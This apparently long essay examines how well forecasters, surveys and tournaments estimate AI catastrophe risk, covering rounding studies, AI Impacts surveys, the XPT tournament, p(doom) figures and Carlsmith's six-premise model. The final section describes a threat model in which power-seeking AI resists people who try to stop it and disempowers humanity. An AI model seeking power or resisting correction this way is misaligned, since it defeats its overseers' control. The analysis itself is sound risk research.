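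Each number of bins represents a way of expressing uncertainty in words: two for phrases like "we judge", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for a verbal scale such as ODNI's. The researchers then calculated how much each group's Brier score worsened on each question. They counted questions rather than forecasts so that one person's repeated updates to an answer would not be treated as independent evidence.

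| Group | Average Brier score | ODNI's seven steps | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 6% worse | 15% worse |
| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6% | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 2% | 12% | 31% |

Superforecasters here are the top 2% of performers in each year. The 562% is an average of percentage changes across questions, so it mostly reflects questions on which superforecasters were nearly certain and right. Moving a correct forecast from 97% to 75% multiplies a tiny score by about 70. The 562% can't be the change in their average score, because that would take the score from 0.093 to about 0.62, and someone who only ever says 25% or 75% can't do worse than 0.56. The median losses are a better guide. For superforecasters,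 they are 142% with two bins, 55% with three, 10% with seven equal bins and under 2% with ODNI's scale, which has narrow steps at each end.

Using the official scale reduces accuracy only slightly on questions like these, but using three levels of confidence reduces it a lot. Cutting the scale to four steps would probably lose some accuracy too, at least if the analysts are good.

The loss from rounding also depends on where the forecasts lie. With seven equal bins, rounding superforecasters' estimates near 50% led to a median loss in accuracy of 1%, compared with 32% for estimates below 14% or above 86%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme estimates improved the median score, by 0.5% under the Brier rule and 7.5% under the logarithmic one. Many people who said 2% would have done better to say 7%. The logarithmic figure is less solid because the researchers had to change forecasts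 of exactly 0 or 100%, which made up 19% of the data, to 1% and 99%. These extreme forecasts are the study's closest evidence on small risks, and they support the critics' case for ordinary forecasters but count against it for the best ones.

Easy questions don't explain the main result. Friedman and colleagues excluded near-certain forecasts from the last two weeks before a question closed, split the rest into three groups by time remaining, and found broadly the same pattern in each. The pattern also varied little by a question's region or topic.

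They also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding did no detectable harm, which averaged 6.1 per question. In the same test on individuals, the average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. That is good evidence that superforecasters can tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance, but not that they can tell 17% from 20%. The true limit may be finer, since small losses are hard to detect. For a typical forecaster outside that group, the study's regression implies only three or four bins. Working in a team and an hour of training in probability both raised the number, while education and numeracy had no clear effect.

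This seems to conflict with the War College experiment, where officials who chose words scored better than those who gave percentages, but the two studies tested different things. Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that practised volunteers had already given, whereas the officials had to produce an estimate from scratch. A novice may do better with a list of phrases, but an organisation that gave its good forecasters such a list would lose information.

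### What the questions left out

The average forecast in the study came 76 days before its question closed. More importantly, IARPA picked events that its question writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, according to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). Asking whether 100 million people would die in a nuclear war the next day would have been useless for comparing forecasters, because everyone would have got it right.

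Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and his colleagues had called superforecasting a "masquerade" that judged extreme risks through sports-like contests. Tetlock and colleagues replied that this was never the aim. They conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and that nobody had tested this.

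A rough calculation shows why forecasters would help less with rare events even if their skill didn't diminish. In one illustration, superforecasters who flag half the events that will happen also flag 16% of those that won't. If half of all candidate events happen, about three in four flags are right. If one in a thousand happens, only 0.3% of flags are right. To catch 99% of the events that will happen, they would have to flag 90% of those that won't.

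Tetlock and colleagues also point out that Taleb's group wants strong precautions against systemic risks but not against frivolous ones, and that you can't separate the two without judging how likely each threat is. This shows that people can't avoid judging rare risks, but not that anyone is good at it. A good record on ordinary events isn't enough to show that either. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cites a demonstration that forecasts can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extremes.

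### Can a track record expose someone who overstates tiny risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think tournament scores can show who is better at forecasting very unlikely events. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is therefore the better forecaster, but they estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

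The Brier figure is easy to check. G errs only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%. The average penalty on those is a third of 0.01², so across all events it is about 0.00000033 per forecast. Luck, meanwhile, moves the score on a single question by about 0.2 in either direction. Over *N* questions each, the difference between two forecasters' average scores varies by about 0.28/√*N* through luck alone, and F's advantage has to be 1.64 times that:

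1.64 × 0.28 / √*N* = 0.00000033, so *N* ≈ 2 trillion

The same calculation for the logarithmic rule gives about 2 billion. Their figure is lower because it leaves out constant factors, so on their assumptions the problem is worse than they say.

However, the number needed is so large mainly because F and G are assumed to forecast *different* events, so differences in luck swamp the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them and the luck cancels. The number needed then falls to roughly 80,000 under the Brier rule and 110,000 under the logarithmic one.

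Nearly all of those questions are still wasted, because only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If the organisers asked only about events that unlikely, they would need about 800 questions under the Brier rule and 1,100 under the logarithmic rule. A tournament could ask that many, though *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes only about a hundred to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

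Large overestimates would show up sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the figures were right, the chance of this was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of tail risks (very unlikely, extreme outcomes) "simply empirically undetectable".

A narrower version of their argument holds. Three hundred non-events are evidence against a probability of 1%, but they don't support a figure as low as one in a million. About 30,000 non-events would be needed for equally strong evidence against one in 10,000. A forecaster who gave every event 0% would also score very well until one happened. Organisers also sometimes record the wrong outcome, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that this can stop a scoring rule from rewarding honest answers.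 If they get one question in 200 wrong, one-in-a-million events will seem to happen about 0.5% of the time, and G's inflated figures will score better than F's true ones.

An overall score can also hide how well someone forecasts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. Perfect foresight on the rarer events would improve the overall Brier score only from 0.149 to 0.125. Telling 40% chances from 60% ones would improve it even less, to 0.144, so the paper is wrong to say of this example that no amount of skill on very rare events could make up for failing to tell them apart. The claim holds only when the rare events have a base rate below about 1%, but the catastrophes at issue in this debate probably are that unlikely in any given year.

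Narayanan and Kapoor add that no scoring rule adequately penalises overstated tail risks. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, have since designed a proper rule that lets evaluators adjust the penalties for overstatement and understatement. But evaluators would still lack rare events to score, and a question about coups would still not resemble a question about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this last problem by arguing that if a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the prediction.

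### Forecasts that take too long to check

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Tetlock and colleagues propose a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve in time. Organisers divide good forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. They reason that if you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best prediction of its answer is your own best guess at the truth.

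They admit that this can go wrong. Suppose three people must say how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on zero with no effort, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The first two answers no longer win if the others know that one person will always do the modelling, and if everyone also expects serious work to lead to the same answer. The second condition fits AI catastrophe poorly, because people who have studied the question for years still disagree.

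Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. One group expected Brier scoring, another expected reciprocal scoring, and a third knew that accuracy would earn them nothing. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier scoring group.

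That is encouraging, but the reciprocal group was predicting the answers of superforecasters who expected a Brier score, so its target was tied to what would happen by the end of the month. On extinction by 2100, each group would be predicting another group's answers, which would have no such tie to the outcome.

The paper discusses four other problems. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect in others, ignore information that only they have, do too little work, or collude with a friend in the other group. The paper proposes large teams as a remedy for the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This calculation repeats the reactor engineers' mistake of assuming independence. If the article is in a language that none of the 50 reads, they will all miss it.

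*Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on because they expect others to, but a famous published number is a Schelling point too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that once a tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can start from those and adjust them a little. The estimates would then converge without any new evidence, much as critics say happened with climate sensitivity.

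Forecasts about short-run indicators can be checked because the questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. It also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, where 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes three years later. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate on those 38. The two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 differed about eightfold, and their similar short-run accuracy gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

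A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else does, which is closer to what a government wants to know, but it is easy to misread. As Karger and colleagues point out, a forecaster who is sure that mask mandates save lives might still predict more deaths if a mandate passes, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, the chance of an AI catastrophe given strict regulation might be higher than the chance without it, because governments would regulate after a scare. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect at once, with everything else unchanged. That is the right question for a policymaker, but nobody ever observes the answer, so the forecasts have to be scored with something like reciprocal scoring.

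### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have probably caught up with skilled people on ordinary tournament questions. On early versions of ForecastBench, a continually updated test, the best models had Brier scores of about 0.122, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). The general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI forecasters had probably matched skilled humans on the same test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

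Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily explain the summer 2026 gap. Humans still took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

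It is less clear how far this skill extends. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that the experts he spoke to still rated them below top superforecasters on conditional questions. Researchers are using a strategy game to test AI systems on causal questions, because the researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

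Both kinds of forecaster have struggled to predict AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, but a single miss at 5% proves little, since one in twenty such events should happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that they repeatedly underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. These misses aren't independent, because one misjudgement about the pace of progress would make all the forecasts wrong. Still, they are direct evidence that a good record in geopolitics need not carry over to AI.

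None of these results concerns events with a probability below 1%. AI forecasters could make that gap easier to study, because a system could quickly answer a thousand questions about rare events that would take a human team a long time, and could answer them again every month. Such a test could show whether bank failures, coups and dam collapses happen about 1% of the time when the system gives them a 1% probability. It would not show whether the same system's 1% estimate for human extinction was equally reliable.

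## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so most published estimates of the risk from AI are people's judgements. Researchers have asked several thousand people for theirs since 2016. The median answers range from less than one in a million to about 50%, depending on who answered and how the question was asked.

### The AI Impacts surveys

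AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but had not published the 2024 results by October 2025. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

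| What causes the disaster | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is double that in the first, although it should not be higher, because loss of control is only one way in which AI advances could cause the disaster. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster feel more probable. Friedman's officials made a similar mistake when they overestimated whichever terrorist group the question named.

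Respondents also disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16%, while the median was 5%. A journalist could report either figure as what researchers think.

Answers about timing depended even more on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. They also gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Problem, within 27 years. AI solved a Millennium Problem in 2026, three years after the survey.

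The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task had moved 13 years closer since 2022, but the median risk estimate had not changed. On a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median answer has been 5% since 2016. Respondents may think the danger doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives, or they may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

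About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but 85% of the researchers did not respond to the survey. Based on the survey alone, the share among all the researchers could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to about 94%, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they had no obvious reason to join a survey to raise the alarm.

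Respondents who could barely remember considering the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence against the charge that activists inflated the result, but it also somewhat weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert knowledge.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the survey questions also covered permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. AI Impacts concedes that the share of the 5% referring to literal extinction is unclear and may be low.

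The survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried. Other surveys support this, though their figures differ. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) cite a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

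### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for more effort. From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and specialists wrote out their reasoning, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others. They gave these median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
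|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The intervals for superforecasters and AI experts overlap, so even the eightfold gap between the groups is uncertain. Specialists in nuclear weapons and disease gave about the same answer as AI specialists, which suggests that technical knowledge of AI was not the main reason for the gap.

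Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other despite months of argument. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Karger's team thinks this pattern is consistent with people looking for evidence to confirm their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. It is also consistent with a sincere belief that the danger begins only once AI is far more capable, and the forecasts alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

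Other results suggest that the estimates partly reflect temperament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who estimated a higher risk from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from engineered diseases and nuclear war. The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates for every kind of disaster. This supports the lower estimates only if people who understand others' opinions better also tend to understand AI better.

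Selection and anchoring may also have influenced the estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about AI. The briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. The superforecasters had the same material and still ended up with far lower estimates, so it cannot have anchored everyone.

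The organisers later ran a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, the 250-fold gap that Lohn discusses. The two groups were closer on whether AI would harm humanity in the longer run. Much of their disagreement came from general views about how the world works rather than from facts about AI.

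### How the format moves the answer

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they asked for percentages, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude for the risk from AI.

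Neither figure seems to give a government any information about the risk. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which change caused the drop. Percentages may have led people to choose familiar numbers between 1 and 99, while the lightning example may have led them to choose tiny ones. A better experiment would give one group "0.0003%" and another "1 in 300,000" for the same event.

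AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were confused in this way. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a fair point about the median, though some respondents who answered 1% may well have meant something much smaller. AI Impacts knew of no repeat of the experiment, so nobody can say how much AI experts' answers would fall if they saw the same examples.

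There may be no neutral way to ask about very unlikely events. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a note from the organisers, says that people usually ignore such events but give them too much weight once asked about them.

Changing the definition of the disaster has a smaller but still large effect. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI *catastrophe* by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which was more than five times their figure for extinction. Two people who put AI risk at 0.4% and 2% could therefore agree completely, if the first means extinction and the second means catastrophe.

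### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The 38 questions resolved by September 2025 showed that participants had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
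| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI progress would have got all four wrong. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 if the results amount to one observation.

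The experts did not do better overall, because they were further off on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less accurate on climate technology but more accurate in the other field. Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

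The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. But the accuracy score covers all 38 questions, including some on other subjects such as hydrogen prices, so it doesn't measure skill at judging AI alone. Someone could also predict accurately how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

Still, the surprise about progress does affect the superforecasters' low figure. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% on the assumption that AI able to do most human work, or to transform the economy, would arrive by 2070. Call extinction X and the arrival of such AI A. The overall probability must be at least as large as the part that comes through A:

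P(X) ≥ P(X|A) × P(A)

So a person who held both medians could give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, since 0.225% / 1% = 22.5%. After the progress of the past four years, that looks far too low. If the same person now raised that chance to 90% and kept the 1%, their estimate of extinction risk would be at least 0.9%, four times the original figure. That is still below the AI experts' 3%, and the 1% remains untested.

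### Newer panels and audiences

The institute now runs a continuing panel of AI experts, LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and doing years of research in days. A reader noticed that the experts had instead been asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best, and the institute corrected its wording. The two quantities can be very different. If every expert were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, the average answer would be 25%, even if nobody thought the scenario had a 25% chance of coming true.

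Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about the panel's fifth survey, which the institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how people describe them, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

Some newer estimates of catastrophe are much higher than those from 2022 and 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard University. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The paper attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, and adds that AI had advanced since 2023 and that its question included the word "unimpeded". In February 2026, 59 attendees at another event gave a median estimate of 25% for human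 extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Metaculus users gave lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

| Who answered | When | Disaster caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
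| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% (mean) |
| Harvard audience | published 2026 | extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% (mean) |

Readers can't tell from the table how much opinion has changed since 2022, because no two rows have the same population, question and type of average. Measuring the change requires asking the same kind of people the same question again, as AI Impacts does.

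### What one person's number conveys

A person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is often called their p(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at the extremes: Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who considers the risk effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%.

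Field found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that opinion falls into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Reading more about AI safety might make the sceptics worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and a survey can't show which came first.

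These numbers show which camp someone belongs to and roughly how strongly they feel, but rarely much more, partly because people tend to drop the definition when they repeat the number. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including one in ten from AI. He counted any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, but *The Economics of p(doom)* presents his figures as the chance of human extinction by 2100.

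People also disagree about what counts as a high probability. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and say they would reserve the label for figures about a thousand times lower. Numbers are supposed to be clearer than words, but listeners needed Khan's label to learn that she considered 15% low.

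A p(doom) also need not come from a calculation. One tournament participant put the risk of AI extinction at 22% in 2022 and later moved to "probably in the 30s", while admitting to not having built a model recently. The participant was honestly describing a feeling that had grown stronger, and quoting it as "a forecaster's estimate of 30%" would give it more authority than the participant claimed.

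### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that none of these estimates should inform policy. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic that a probability is right only by deriving it from past cases, deducing it from a theory, or pointing to their own forecasting record.

People have proposed estimating the risk of AI catastrophe from past cases such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

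One example of a good deduction is from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out what the man is searching for and where it might be. There is no similar theory for deducing the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't address loss of control. The reasons tournament participants wrote down were mostly stories, such as one about an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster and kills everyone by accident.

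The resolved questions have strengthened their argument about track records. When they wrote, no one could yet check whether accuracy was correlated with a particular view of the risk, and so far it isn't. But the same results weaken their advice that anyone who must use these numbers should prefer the forecasters' to the AI experts'. They based that advice on earlier research in which specialists did worse than trained forecasters. In the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the forecasters did worse on AI.

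They also argue that selection inflates the estimates. People go into AI research because they think it will change the world, and they can easily come to believe that the change might be catastrophic. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction, and they tend to keep that opinion because there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind.

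This seems right about audiences at AI risk events and may be partly right about the tournament's experts. It fits the AI Impacts survey less well, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median. Selection could also work the other way, because someone convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it and so be missing from a survey of AI researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That argument is about how governments should act, and it gives no reason to think the true risk is lower than the estimates. It has since become clear that forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress.

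### Replies

A product manager at Metaculus answered that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the manager asked by how much.

The manager also illustrated how numbers can make a disagreement productive. One person puts AI risk at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of AI risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%.

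Only the second person's figures are consistent. The first person's 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk afterwards, gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk this person started with. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "negligible" and "a bit more worrying", so the example supports the manager's point, though probably not in the way intended. It also shows how easily someone who works in forecasting can make mistakes with very small probabilities.

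The manager also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing predictions that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good counterexample to the claim that forecasting fails whenever reference classes are poor. But those forecasters could follow reports of troops gathering at the border, and nobody agrees on what the equivalent would be for AI.

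The most effective reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions are unnecessary. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. I find no answer in the essay.

Another reader raised a problem that affects high and low estimates equally. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for the Earth and are sure that governments will deflect it. The chance of disaster is close to zero, but only because governments will act, so it would be foolish to cite that figure as a reason to do nothing. For asteroids, analysts can avoid the confusion by estimating the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part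 of ordinary product development. Most of the surveys don't specify how much of this effort, or of any government's, respondents should assume. Two people who both answer 10% may therefore disagree completely about what would happen if nobody took further precautions.

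## Calculating AI risk step by step

An analyst can split the route to AI catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, as reactor engineers do with event trees, rather than ask people for one overall probability. This lets readers see where the result comes from, but it doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate, because most of the figures for AI are still people's judgements.

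### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. The worry is that such a system would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and would resist people who tried to stop it.

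| By 2070, assuming the premises above are true | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
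| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said the numbers "should be held very lightly". His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He got about 1% when he used low probabilities for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones.

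Much smaller changes also affect the total. Lowering every premise by ten points gives 1.6%, and raising every premise by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. In the forecasting tournaments, the average superforecaster could round forecasts to steps of about nine points without losing accuracy, on questions that resolved within months. Nobody has shown that anyone can be more precise on a question like how hard it will be to build safe APS systems. So the calculation supports a statement like "probably somewhere between 1% and a few tens of per cent", and quoting the 5% alone would be false precision.

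In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't explain the whole change. If companies were certain to be able to build APS systems, his other figures would multiply to 7.9%, and if the incentives were certain too, they would multiply to 9.9%. To get above 10%, he must also have become more pessimistic about a later step, or about routes to disaster that his premises leave out.

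After the progress of 2026, the premise that APS systems are feasible should get a probability well above 65%. But even raising it to 100% would increase Carlsmith's original total by only about half, unless greater capability also makes the later steps more likely, for example by leaving less time to make the systems safe.

### Does multiplying push the total down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has called arguments of this form the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways in which they can go wrong.

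People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a six-step disaster at most a 53% chance and a twelve-step one at most 28%, whatever the evidence. An analyst could lower the estimated risk just by splitting the same events into more steps.

When estimating the chance of each step, people may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, two particular failures each have a 70% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each failure then has a 40% chance overall, and multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%. But the chance that both happen is 25%, the average of 49% and 1%. The failures share a cause, as with the two reactor pumps, so someone who learned of the first would have reason to think control was hard, and should raise the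 chance of the second from 40% to 62.5%.

Finally, disaster may come by a route not on the list. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without meeting the definition of APS. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count disasters in which people use AI to seize power.

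The direction of the bias depends on how an analyst sets up the problem. If six events each have an 80% chance of happening, the risk of disaster is 26% when all six are needed to cause it and 74% when all six are needed to prevent it. Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, but this doesn't test the effect of the setup, because in both versions humanity is safe if any one premise is false.

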